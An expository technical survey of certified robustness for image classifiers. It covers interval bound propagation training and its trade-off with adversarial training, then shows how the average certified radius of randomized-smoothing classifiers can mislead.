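IBP keeps a lower and an upper limit on the value of every unit in the network. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, made it practical for training. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\epsilon$, each input number $x_i$ can lie anywhere between $x_i-\epsilon$ and $x_i+\epsilon$. It is convenient to describe such an interval by its centre $\mu$ and its radius $r$, which is half its width. A layer that multiplies by a weight matrix $W$ and adds $b$ then gives

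$$\mu_k = W\mu_{k-1} + b, \qquad r_k = |W|\,r_{k-1},$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU acts on the two ends of the interval separately and replaces a negative end with zero.

Take an input $(x_1,x_2)=(0.6,\,0.4)$ with $\epsilon=0.1$, and a network with two hidden units and one output, the margin:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad m=h_1-h_2-0.5.$$

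The sum has centre 1.0 and radius 0.2, so $h_1$ lies in [0.8, 1.2]. The difference has centre 0.2 and the same radius, so $h_2$ lies in [0, 0.4]. The margin has centre 0.3 and radius 0.4, because the two radii add up, so it lies in [−0.1, 0.7]. The radius has doubled at each layer. Since the lower end is negative, IBP proves nothing about this input.

Yet the input is robust, because $h_1-h_2$ equals $2x_2$ everywhere in the box, so the margin $2x_2-0.5$ is always at least 0.1. IBP fails to prove this because it combines the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$, which occur at different inputs, the first at $x_1=0.5$ and the second at $x_1=0.7$.

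A network with the single hidden unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2)$ has the same margin throughout the box, and IBP bounds that margin within [0.1, 0.5], which proves it is positive. Like deleting a pair of cancelling units, this rewriting makes the network easier to verify but no more robust. An IBP loss rewards such rewriting. It also rewards shrinking the weights until the output changes more slowly, which narrows the intervals too. Smaller weights can make the network more robust, but they also limit the functions it can represent.

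### From a bound to a training loss

To get a loss, Gowal and colleagues build a vector of worst-case class scores $\hat z(\epsilon)$, taking the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limit for every other class. They feed it to the usual cross-entropy loss $\ell$ and mix the result with the ordinary loss on the unchanged input:

$$L=\kappa\,\ell(z,y)+(1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z(\epsilon),y).$$

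Training starts with $\epsilon=0$ and $\kappa=1$, which is ordinary training, then gradually raises $\epsilon$ to its full value and lowers $\kappa$ to $1/2$. Starting at the full $\epsilon$ makes the intervals so wide that training becomes unstable. IBP takes about as much computation as two passes through the network. On a small network for MNIST, an epoch of IBP training took 3.5 seconds, compared with 8.5 seconds for adversarial training with seven PGD steps and two minutes for an earlier certified method with a tighter bound.

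The trained networks had surprisingly tight intervals. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP alone certified 31.6% of test images, nearly as many as the 32.0% certified by a far slower exact solver. The previous record was 21.8%. The intervals were looser at 2/255, where IBP certified 44.1% and the exact solver certified 50.0%.

Surprisingly, interval training often gives higher certified accuracy than training with tighter bounds. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović and Balunović, 2021) attributes this to two other properties of a bound, its continuity and its sensitivity, which affect how well training can minimise the resulting loss.

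Pure IBP training costs a lot of accuracy on unaltered images. More recent methods therefore mix it with adversarial training. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) describes a family of losses with a coefficient $\alpha$, where 0 gives the adversarial loss and 1 gives the verified loss. Two members of the family are

$$L_{\text{MTL-IBP}}=(1-\alpha)L_{\text{adv}}+\alpha L_{\text{IBP}},\qquad L_{\text{Exp-IBP}}=L_{\text{adv}}^{\,1-\alpha}\,L_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}.$$

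The adversarial loss is too low whenever the attack misses the worst point, and the IBP loss is too high because the intervals are too wide. A mixture of the two may be closer to the true worst-case loss than either. The mixture is not a guaranteed upper bound, but the proofs are still sound because a verifier checks the finished network. A related method, SABR, uses the attack to find a point with high loss and computes IBP bounds only on a small box around it.

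In deep networks, adding the adversarial and IBP losses (MTL-IBP) behaves very differently from multiplying them (Exp-IBP). For an 18-layer network at 24/255, De Palma and colleagues measured an average IBP loss of $2.2\times10^{16}$ before training. With an adversarial loss of 2 and $\alpha=0.02$, MTL-IBP would come to about $4.4\times10^{14}$, nearly all of it from the IBP loss, while Exp-IBP would come to 4.2. On this network they used $\alpha=0.02$ for Exp-IBP but had to lower it to $10^{-8}$ for MTL-IBP.

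### The evidence that provability costs resistance

Early comparisons suggested that IBP training can leave a network less accurate under attack than adversarial training does. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, at a perturbation size of 1/255, Gowal and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 30.0% accuracy under PGD and their IBP-trained network kept 9.1%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP did better among the network sizes they trained, but the best adversarially trained network known at the time kept 47.0% accuracy under PGD with 20 steps, compared with 39.9% for their largest IBP network.

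De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, made the comparison systematic. They trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), for both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ limits. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack competed with four certified methods: IBP, a faster variant called Fast-IBP, and two methods with tighter bounds, CROWN-IBP and COAP. AutoAttack then tested every network. On CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ limits, these were the accuracies under attack:

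| Limit | Adversarial training | COAP | Fast-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 62.2% | 57.3% | 52.4% |
| 4/255 | 49.4% | 39.1% | 41.5% |
| 8/255 | 30.2% | 22.5% | 32.5% |

Under $\ell_2$ limits, the differences were larger. At 36/255, adversarial training reached 70.2%, COAP 55.3% and Fast-IBP 15.1%. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training led the best certified method by up to 20 points.

Fast-IBP, a certified training method, did narrowly beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and it won on MNIST at every $\ell_\infty$ limit, by 89.6% to 67.9% at the largest, 0.4. De Palma and colleagues object that the methods had different schedules and optimisers, and that the adversarially trained networks were weak. A better baseline would probably reverse the narrow win at 8/255, but it would only widen certified training's deficit at the smaller limits.

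One experiment rules out, for a simplified threat model, the possibility that adversarially trained networks look better only because AutoAttack misses more of their weak points. De Bartolomeis and colleagues let the attacker move only along a fixed set of random perpendicular directions, so they could find the worst change by searching along each line and measure robust accuracy exactly. COAP still did worse than adversarial training, by up to 5 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 45 points on an artificial task of telling two concentric spheres apart.

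They attribute the deficit of certified training to ReLUs whose input can change sign within the allowed set, because bounds are loosest at these units. If the bounds are loose enough, they include outputs in another class that no allowed input produces, and training then penalises the network for mistakes that no attacker could cause. On the spheres, both the number of these units and the deficit grew when the limit was larger, when the gap between the classes was smaller, and when the attacker could move more directly towards the other class. This evidence is correlational, because nobody can change the number of these units without changing something else in the network.

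### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training with ten PGD steps is expensive, so many researchers use an attack with a single step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) goes straight to a corner of the allowed box:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x,y).$$

This works if the loss is close to linear inside the box. But training can make the loss nonlinear, so that the corner FGSM picks is harmless while other points in the box still fool the network. Accuracy under FGSM then rises sharply and accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero. This is called catastrophic overfitting. When De Palma and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255, it happened about halfway through the 30 epochs. At 24/255, accuracy under PGD had reached zero by the third epoch. Testing these networks with FGSM alone would have produced high scores that didn't carry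 over to PGD.

A variant called N-FGSM first adds strong random noise, which prevents the collapse at smaller limits but not reliably at larger ones. An IBP term instead covers every point in the box at once, so a network that is safe only at the corners still has wide intervals and a high IBP loss.

De Palma and colleagues first tuned the coefficient for certified accuracy, on the 18-layer network with N-FGSM at 8/255. Exp-IBP reached almost 20% certified accuracy, measured with IBP, but its accuracy under PGD was much lower than that of N-FGSM alone. MTL-IBP also lost accuracy under PGD, and its certified accuracy was almost zero. These results agree with the usual view in the field.

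They then tuned for resistance instead. With a suitable coefficient, both mixed losses prevented catastrophic overfitting under plain FGSM at 8/255 and at 24/255. They picked the coefficients on the test set here, so the result shows that prevention is possible but gives little evidence of how well it works on new data. In the next experiment they used N-FGSM and chose coefficients by AutoAttack accuracy on held-out training images. At 24/255 on CIFAR-10, where N-FGSM alone collapsed, Exp-IBP reached 13.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adversarial training with five PGD steps (PGD-5) reached 12.4% with slightly more computation, and PGD-10 reached 15.8%.

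The same coefficients made results worse at 12/255, where N-FGSM was still working well. On CIFAR-100, the mixed losses prevented the collapse but reduced accuracy under attack at most limits. On photographs of house numbers, N-FGSM never collapsed, and adding the MTL-IBP term caused catastrophic overfitting at 12/255.

De Palma and colleagues also propose a cheaper penalty, ForwAbs. It needs one extra pass through the network instead of two, because it ignores the centres and the ReLUs and tracks only the widths:

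$$\bar\delta^{1}=2\epsilon\,|W^{1}|\mathbf 1,\qquad \bar\delta^{k}=|W^{k}|\,\bar\delta^{k-1}.$$

The training loss is the adversarial loss plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the final widths. In the two-layer example, the widths are 0.4 for each hidden unit and 0.8 for the margin. These equal the IBP widths because no ReLU clips an interval, but in most networks they are larger. The final widths depend only on the weights and on $\epsilon$, and dividing them by $2\epsilon$ gives an upper bound on each output's Lipschitz constant in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. ForwAbs therefore penalizes the network's sensitivity everywhere, not only near the training images. It too prevented catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10, and reached 12.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at 24/255.

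### Pure IBP at large radii

The most surprising result came from a seven-layer network and a longer schedule of 160 epochs. Here De Palma and colleagues tuned Exp-IBP and ForwAbs separately for 8/255 and 24/255, and used the 24/255 coefficients again at 16/255. They also included pure IBP, which uses no attack in training. The accuracies under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs, were:

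| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% |
| N-FGSM with Exp-IBP | 38.44% | 20.72% | 14.79% |
| PGD-5 | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% |
| PGD-10 | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% |
| Pure IBP | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% |

At 8/255, pure IBP was almost 11 points behind PGD-10. At 16/255 it was slightly ahead, though the confidence intervals overlapped, and at 24/255 it was clearly ahead.

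No stronger attack could reverse the result at 24/255, because the IBP networks' average certified accuracy (16.56%) is higher than the PGD-10 networks' accuracy under AutoAttack (15.14%).

The practical value of these networks is questionable. On unaltered images, the IBP networks were right 23.5% of the time and the PGD-10 networks 40.0%. A program that always answers "cat" is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, and it is perfectly certifiable because no attack can change its answer.

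At 8/255, certified accuracy alone would have been a poor guide to accuracy under attack. IBP certified 29.0% of images for the IBP-trained networks and none for the others, although the others all did much better under attack. The Exp-IBP networks had an average IBP loss of about 49,000, compared with 1.9 million for N-FGSM, and their accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.7 points higher. Narrower intervals may have helped a little here, even though they were still far too wide to certify any images.

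On CIFAR-100 at 24/255, PGD-10 reached 6.2%, ForwAbs 4.3% and pure IBP 3.8%. De Palma and colleagues suggest that the larger number of classes makes the trade-off worse.

### CTBench and the work of 2026

CTBench implements the main certified training methods in one library, using the same seven-layer network and tuning each method systematically for certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues included two adversarial training methods as baselines, ordinary PGD training and the more recent EDAC. The table gives the adversarially trained networks' accuracy under AutoAttack. For the certified networks, it gives the range from certified accuracy to accuracy under a combination of PGD and the verifier's search for counterexamples.

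| Data and limit | PGD training | EDAC | IBP | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.97% | 98.95% | 98.26–98.27% | 98.37–98.44% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83% | 95.02% | 93.80–94.30% | 93.90–94.55% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41% | 72.42% | 55.99–56.10% | 64.41–67.69% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.93% | 42.48% | 35.28–35.48% | 35.41–36.02% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16% | 33.16% | 19.82–19.84% | 27.73–28.49% |

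At the smaller perturbation limit on each dataset, adversarial training did better under attack than MTL-IBP, by nearly 5 points on CIFAR-10. At the larger limits, MTL-IBP matched or beat PGD training, but EDAC, another form of adversarial training, was still ahead of MTL-IBP, by more than 6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Whether certified training has caught up at 8/255 therefore depends on which adversarial training method it is compared with.

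The table also shows a case where a higher score came with better resistance. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy was 55.99% for IBP and 64.41% for MTL-IBP. The IBP network's true robust accuracy can't be above 56.10%, because attacks broke the rest, so the MTL-IBP network's is at least 8.3 points higher. The same reasoning works on Tiny ImageNet. A large rise in certified accuracy can therefore be good evidence of better resistance when both networks were trained for certification. It is almost no help in judging whether a certified network is harder to fool than an adversarially trained one, whose certified accuracy is about zero.

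Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, train a student network to match the class probabilities of an adversarially trained teacher of the same design, even when an attack has altered the student's input. An IBP term makes the student provable. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack was 72.4%, with nothing certified. The student's certified accuracy was 65.1%, and its accuracy under attack was 68.4%. A student trained without the IBP term reached 73.6% under attack, so the drop came from the IBP term rather than the copying. At 8/255, accuracy under attack fell from 42.0% to 36.7%.

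On MNIST at 0.3, accuracy under attack rose instead, from 93.8% to 94.6%. The student's certified accuracy of 93.98% was just above the teacher's 93.83% accuracy under attack, so the student provably improved on the teacher, but the provable gain is only 15 images out of 10,000.

Certified accuracy can mislead even in a comparison of two certified methods. Melis and colleagues trained a rival method, CC-DIST, with the same teacher and the same library. CC-DIST trains the student to imitate the teacher's internal features instead of its class probabilities. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, their own method had higher certified accuracy than CC-DIST (65.2% against 59.8%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (68.4% against 70.0%). The same pattern held on Tiny ImageNet. A network's true robust accuracy lies between its two scores, and the range for CC-DIST contains the range for the other method, so these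 results don't settle which network is more robust. The extra 5 points of certified accuracy could well come entirely from easier verification.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) questions how researchers choose the configurations behind such figures. Most papers report one configuration per method, at whatever balance of clean and certified accuracy their authors preferred. Kaulen and colleagues instead ran 300 automated trials for each method and setting, and kept every configuration that no other beat on both measures. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the newer methods SABR and MTL-IBP still gave the best results. At 8/255, plain IBP and CROWN-IBP were among the best whenever clean accuracy mattered more, and certified accuracy had hardly improved since IBP training began.

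They did not measure accuracy under attack, so their results can't show directly whether a gain transfers, but they do show that a small gain in certified accuracy may mean little. Tuning on the test set is common in this field, and CTBench does it too. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on held-out training images instead, the results on CIFAR-10 were worse for every method. The proofs for individual test images hold either way, but the statistical guarantee for new images assumes that the test images weren't used to choose the network. The 0.13-point difference between IBP and MTL-IBP at 8/255 in CTBench is far too small to support a ranking.

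### Why radius, depth, schedule and tuning matter

A larger radius gives an attack more space to search, so an attack with few steps probably misses more during training. The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this. Training with ten PGD steps instead of five raised accuracy under AutoAttack by a factor of 1.08 at 8/255 and 1.32 at 24/255. IBP's bounds cover the whole box, which helps more when attacks search it poorly. At a small radius, a few PGD steps already find most of the adversarial examples, and the main effect of the interval term is to rule out networks that are robust but hard to bound. Nobody has shown that this is the whole explanation, and De Palma and colleagues did not test training with more than ten steps. The type of bound also matters. As the radius grew from 2/255 to 4/255, COAP fell further behind adversarial training, while Fast-IBP caught up.

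Depth hurts because each layer multiplies the radii again. Before training, the IBP loss at 24/255 averaged about 11,000 for a five-layer network, 870,000 for the seven-layer one and $2.2\times10^{16}$ for the 18-layer one. Reducing a larger initial loss requires constraining the weights more, which leaves less freedom to fit the data. With the short schedule, Exp-IBP reached 13.7% accuracy under AutoAttack with 18 layers, 14.5% with seven and 15.3% with five, where it matched PGD-10.

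The length of the training schedule affects both methods. IBP training needs time to widen the box gradually, and pure IBP did not work on the 18-layer network with the short schedule. But adversarial training did worse with more epochs. At 24/255, the seven-layer PGD-10 networks had 16.0% accuracy under AutoAttack after the short schedule and 15.1% after the long one. Using the short schedule for PGD-10 therefore removes more than half of pure IBP's lead at that radius, leaving IBP's certified 16.56% only about half a point ahead.

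The metric developers tune for may matter most. Published seven-layer networks trained with mixed losses and tuned for certified accuracy kept at most 36.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a coefficient of 0.5. De Palma and colleagues got 38.4% with a coefficient a hundred times smaller. They also nearly misjudged their own penalty, ForwAbs, because their first search on the five-layer network tried only large values of $\lambda$. With those values, the network could be certified on many images but resisted attacks poorly. A value a billion times smaller gave much better resistance.

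Melis and colleagues tested their method on Tiny ImageNet while lowering the IBP coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0005. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose as the coefficient fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped steeply. A developer who starts with too much interval training can therefore improve both measures by reducing it. Below the coefficient where certified accuracy peaks, adding interval training back raises certified accuracy but makes the network easier to attack.

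## Raising the average certified radius of smoothed classifiers

Interval bounds get looser with every layer, so they work best on small networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it only requires running the network on many noisy copies of an input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the method its standard form, and at the time it was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. Researchers often rank training methods for smoothed classifiers by average certified radius (ACR), the mean size of change certified per test input, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. A higher ACR can come with lower robustness, even though every certificate in the average is valid.

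### From votes to a radius

Take any classifier $f$, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ answers with the class that $f$ gives most often when random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every number in the input:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Let $p$ be the probability of the winning class. If $p$ is above 1/2, no change with an $\ell_2$ length below

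$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer of $g$. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$ means that 90% of normally distributed values lie below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean.

The proof asks how many votes an attacker can possibly take away. Changing the input by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. All that is known about $f$ is that it gives the winning class on a share $p$ of the original cloud. Of all such classifiers, the one that loses votes fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, and its share falls to

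$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This stays above 1/2 exactly when $\|\delta\|_2$ is less than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Any other classifier with the same $p$ keeps at least as many votes.

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the certified radius is $0.5\times1.28=0.64$. After a change of length 0.3, the winning class still has at least 75% of the votes. A change of length 0.64 is enough for an attacker to shift every color value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 3 steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

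Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most likely class, then count how many of 100,000 new copies the classifier assigns to that class. From this count they calculate a lower limit on $p$ that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the count is 90,000, the lower limit is 0.897 and the radius is 0.63. With 90 out of 100 copies, the limit would be only 0.775 and the radius 0.38.

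The number of copies also caps the radius. Even if all $n$ copies agree, $p$ might be slightly below 1, and the best lower limit on it is $0.001^{1/n}$. For $\sigma=0.5$, this caps the radius at 0.75 with 100 copies and at 1.91 with 100,000. Ten million copies would raise the cap only to 2.41. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies, and *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying the usual 50,000 test pictures takes over 1,500 GPU-hours.

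Adding more noise raises the cap in proportion to $\sigma$ but makes pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, accuracy without an attack fell from 67% at $\sigma=0.25$ to 44% at $\sigma=1$.

### How the average misleads

For $T$ test inputs $x_i$ with correct classes $y_i$,

$$\mathrm{ACR}=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T} R(x_i)\,\mathbf 1[g(x_i)=y_i].$$

The average certified radius equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Two classifiers with very different curves can have the same average, and a classifier can gain certified accuracy at large radii while losing it at small ones.

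Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a classifier that always gives the same answer can have an arbitrarily large ACR. If there are $K$ classes, at least one input in $K$ belongs to the most common class. A classifier that always answers with that class gets every vote, so its radius on those inputs is at the cap, and

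$$\mathrm{ACR}\ge\frac{\sigma}{K}\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted error probability, usually 0.001. The right-hand side grows without limit as $n$ grows.

A constant answer's ACR grows extremely slowly as copies are added. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma=1$ and 100,000 copies per image, it is 0.38, while the best trained network has 0.844. Reaching 0.844 by adding copies would take about $4\times10^{17}$ per image. Raising $\sigma$ is a much easier way to increase the score, because noise has no effect on a constant answer. At $\sigma=1.5$ the constant answer would get 0.57. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, measured only 0.44 for real networks trained and smoothed with that much noise. Most papers compare methods at the same moderate $\sigma$, which keeps the constant answer from winning on CIFAR-10.

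With fewer classes it can win at ordinary settings. Sun and colleagues imagine a task with two equally common classes and $\sigma=1$. One classifier always gives the same answer. The other is right on every input, with $p=0.9$. Their ACRs depend on the number of noisy copies:

| Noisy copies | Constant answer | $p=0.9$ on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

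The ranking flips twice, although neither classifier has changed. Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier always has the higher average, because its radius keeps growing as copies are added, while the other classifier's can't exceed 1.28. With 100,000 copies, the constant classifier averages about 1.91 and the other about 1.26.

But the constant classifier is wrong on half the inputs even without an attack. For every maximum attack size up to 1.26, its certified accuracy is 50%, while the other classifier's is 100%. The constant classifier's certificates are correct, but the average lets a very large radius on one input make up for a wrong answer on another.

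The formula for the radius has the same effect on a smaller scale. Its slope,

$$\frac{dR}{dp}=\frac{\sigma}{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))},$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density, is about $2.5\sigma$ just above $p=0.5$, $38\sigma$ at 0.99 and $300\sigma$ at 0.999. Below 0.5 there is no certificate, so a small improvement adds nothing. With $\sigma=1$, raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the radius from 2.3 to 3.0. Raising $p$ from 0 to 0.76 on another input adds the same 0.7 to the sum.

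The extra distance between 2.3 and 3.0 matters if attackers can make changes that large. If they are limited to 0.5, it adds no protection, while the other improvement turns an input that the network always got wrong into one that it provably gets right.

### Better averages, worse results on hard inputs

Training methods don't maximise ACR directly, because it depends on counting votes and has no useful gradient. To see whether the bias affects them anyway, Sun and colleagues compared several methods with Gaussian training, which is ordinary training on noisy pictures. SmoothAdv adds adversarial examples to it, Consistency penalises predictions that vary with the noise, and CAT-RS uses different losses for easy and hard inputs. The last row of the table is a recipe of their own, designed to exploit the metric. These are the ACRs and the certified accuracies at several radii on CIFAR-10,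 with $\sigma=1$:

| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.534 | 51.5% | 44.1% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| Consistency | 0.757 | 45.7% | 42.0% | 37.8% | 30.0% | 16.6% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.790 | 43.7% | 40.3% | 36.9% | 30.5% | 18.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 40.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 19.3% |
| Sun and colleagues' recipe | 0.844 | 42.0% | 39.4% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 20.6% |

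Gaussian training has by far the lowest ACR but the highest certified accuracy at radii 0 and 0.25. Its network is provably right on 44.1% of the images under every change up to size 0.25, apart from the small error probability of the certificates. The recipe's network is right on only 42.0% even without an attack, so it is less robust at this radius despite its higher ACR.

At radius 2, the recipe certifies more than three times as many images, but that alone doesn't show which network is harder to fool with changes of that size.

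The higher averages come from a change in the distribution of $p$ over the test images. Compared with Gaussian training, the newer methods leave more images with $p$ close to 1 and more with $p$ close to 0. Images with $p$ close to 1 add a lot to the ACR, while those with $p$ close to 0 lower it no more than other misclassified images do, since a wrong answer counts as zero however many votes it gets. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet. They give the example of a face recognition system that could have a high ACR while never learning to recognise certain people.

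They also calculated the average gradient norm for easy images ($p$ above 0.5) and hard ones ($p$ below 0.5) in finished networks at $\sigma=0.5$, to measure how strongly each kind affects the network's weights. The ratio of easy to hard was 0.45 for Gaussian training, 0.78 for Consistency, 0.99 for a method called SmoothMix, 1.00 for SmoothAdv and 4.28 for CAT-RS. All the newer methods put relatively more emphasis on easy images than Gaussian training does. But the ratio doesn't always rise with ACR. Consistency has a higher ACR than SmoothAdv (0.72 against 0.68) and a lower ratio, so the emphasis on easy images can't be the whole reason for the gains.

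Mohapatra and colleagues had earlier found that the averages hide poor performance on whole classes as well as on individual images. As they raised $\sigma$ from 0.12 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the ACR rose from 0.28 to 0.51, while accuracy on the worst class fell from 67.8% to 42.4%. An average over only the correctly classified images is even more misleading. It rose to 1.80 at $\sigma=3$, where the network classified 1.2% of the worst class correctly. The researchers also prove that smoothing can shrink the region of inputs assigned to a class when other classes surround it, because noise pushes many copies of an input over the border.

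ACR strongly influenced which methods looked like progress. Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on general smoothing methods from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of the papers customised the base model and claimed a state-of-the-art result. Eight of those ten used ACR, and seven of the eight did not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

### Reaching the best average by favouring easy images

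If favouring easy images is enough to raise the ACR, a method that does so openly should match the specialised ones. Sun and colleagues tested this with three changes to Gaussian training:

1. After 60 or 70 of the 150 training epochs, they discard every training image whose estimated $p$ is below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on $\sigma$.
2. They show the remaining images more often the larger their approximate certified radius is, updating the estimate every 10 epochs from 16 noisy copies.
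3. They search for noise that fools the network. Starting from a random noise vector, up to six PGD steps change its direction but keep its length, and stop as soon as the network is wrong.

The search in the third step does not change hard images, because the network already misclassifies them under random noise. On easy images, it finds the rare failures that keep $p$ below 1. At $\sigma=1$, the first step discards 42% of the training set.

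The recipe had the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels, at 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844 for $\sigma=0.25$, 0.5 and 1. CAT-RS, the best earlier method, had 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815. The lead at $\sigma=0.25$ is too small to be meaningful, since the recipe's mean over three runs was 0.561, with a standard deviation of 0.002. The lead at $\sigma=1$ is clear, since the mean there was 0.843. On ImageNet the recipe did not beat the best method, but it achieved 85% to 97% of that method's gain over Gaussian training.

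The first two changes are almost trivial, but the third, the noise search, is a proper form of adversarial training. When the parts were tested separately at $\sigma=0.25$, discarding hard images and reweighting alone raised the ACR from 0.486 to 0.523. Although these two changes favour easy images, accuracy without an attack fell only from 81.3% to 81.1%, and certified accuracy rose at every other radius reported, for example from 66.7% to 69.7% at 0.25. Adding the noise search raised the ACR to 0.564 but lowered accuracy without an attack to 76.6%. At $\sigma=1$, discarding hard images alone cut accuracy from 51.5% to 46.8%. A rise in ACR can therefore reflect a broad improvement or a sacrifice of hard images, and telling them apart requires the certified accuracy at each radius.

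### Attacks on smoothed classifiers

Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be certified if $p$ is all that is known about the base classifier. For a linear classifier, an adversarial example lies just beyond the certified radius, but neural networks usually withstand larger perturbations than their radius certifies.

The certificate also covers an ideal classifier that counts infinitely many votes. A deployed system counts perhaps 100 or 1,000, and Cohen and colleagues let it abstain when the vote is close. An attacker can split the vote almost evenly with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius. The system then often abstains, though it rarely gives a wrong answer.

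Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, compared certified radii with the size of the changes that real attacks need. They ran three black-box attacks, which use only the classifier's answers, on smoothed ImageNet classifiers, with up to 2,000 queries for each of 200 images. The average changes these attacks needed were at least 30 times as large as the certified radii.

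Larger certified radii didn't make these attacks harder. One network, trained on noisy images and smoothed with $\sigma=0.25$, had larger certified radii than an ordinary network smoothed with $\sigma=0.15$, but the two had the same accuracy and withstood the attacks equally well. Against one attack, RayS, the network with the larger radii did worse than the ordinary network without any smoothing.

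Using more copies enlarges the certified radius, but Maho and colleagues' attacks needed larger changes to the image when the classifier used fewer copies. All three attacks search for the exact border between two classes by repeated halving, and with few copies the classifier's answers near the border are so random that the search goes wrong. This randomness doesn't move the border away from the image, so the result is weak evidence that fewer copies give better protection.

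The randomness has less effect on attacks that use gradients. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) compared ordinary smoothing with a version that reuses the same noise for every prediction. With about five or more noisy copies of the input, both versions had the same accuracy under PGD. The resistance to PGD therefore came from averaging the predictions around an input, not from the unpredictability of the noise.

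Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, partly explain the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. The worst-case classifier in Cohen and colleagues' proof switches abruptly from one class to another, whereas a real network's class probabilities change more gradually, especially after training with noise. For a 110-layer network, the estimated local Lipschitz constant fell from 235 without training noise to 19 with noise of $\sigma=0.5$. Delattre and colleagues used this constant to calculate a new radius, and the accuracy it implied was closer to the accuracy they measured under PGD on CIFAR-10. This radius isn't a certificate because, like CLEVER, it relies on an estimated constant. Delattre and colleagues also say their attack probably overstated the network's robustness because it did not target the smoothed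 classifier directly.

These attack experiments show that a larger certified radius can come without better resistance. But none of them compared Gaussian training with the methods that have a higher ACR, so they don't show how much of the gain from 0.534 to 0.844 transfers to unseen attacks at large radii.

### What could replace the average

Sun and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using the average certified radius (ACR) and instead report certified accuracy at each radius, taking the best result over all noise levels. This matches how an engineer would choose a system, by first deciding how large a change to the input matters and then looking for the network with the highest certified accuracy at that size.

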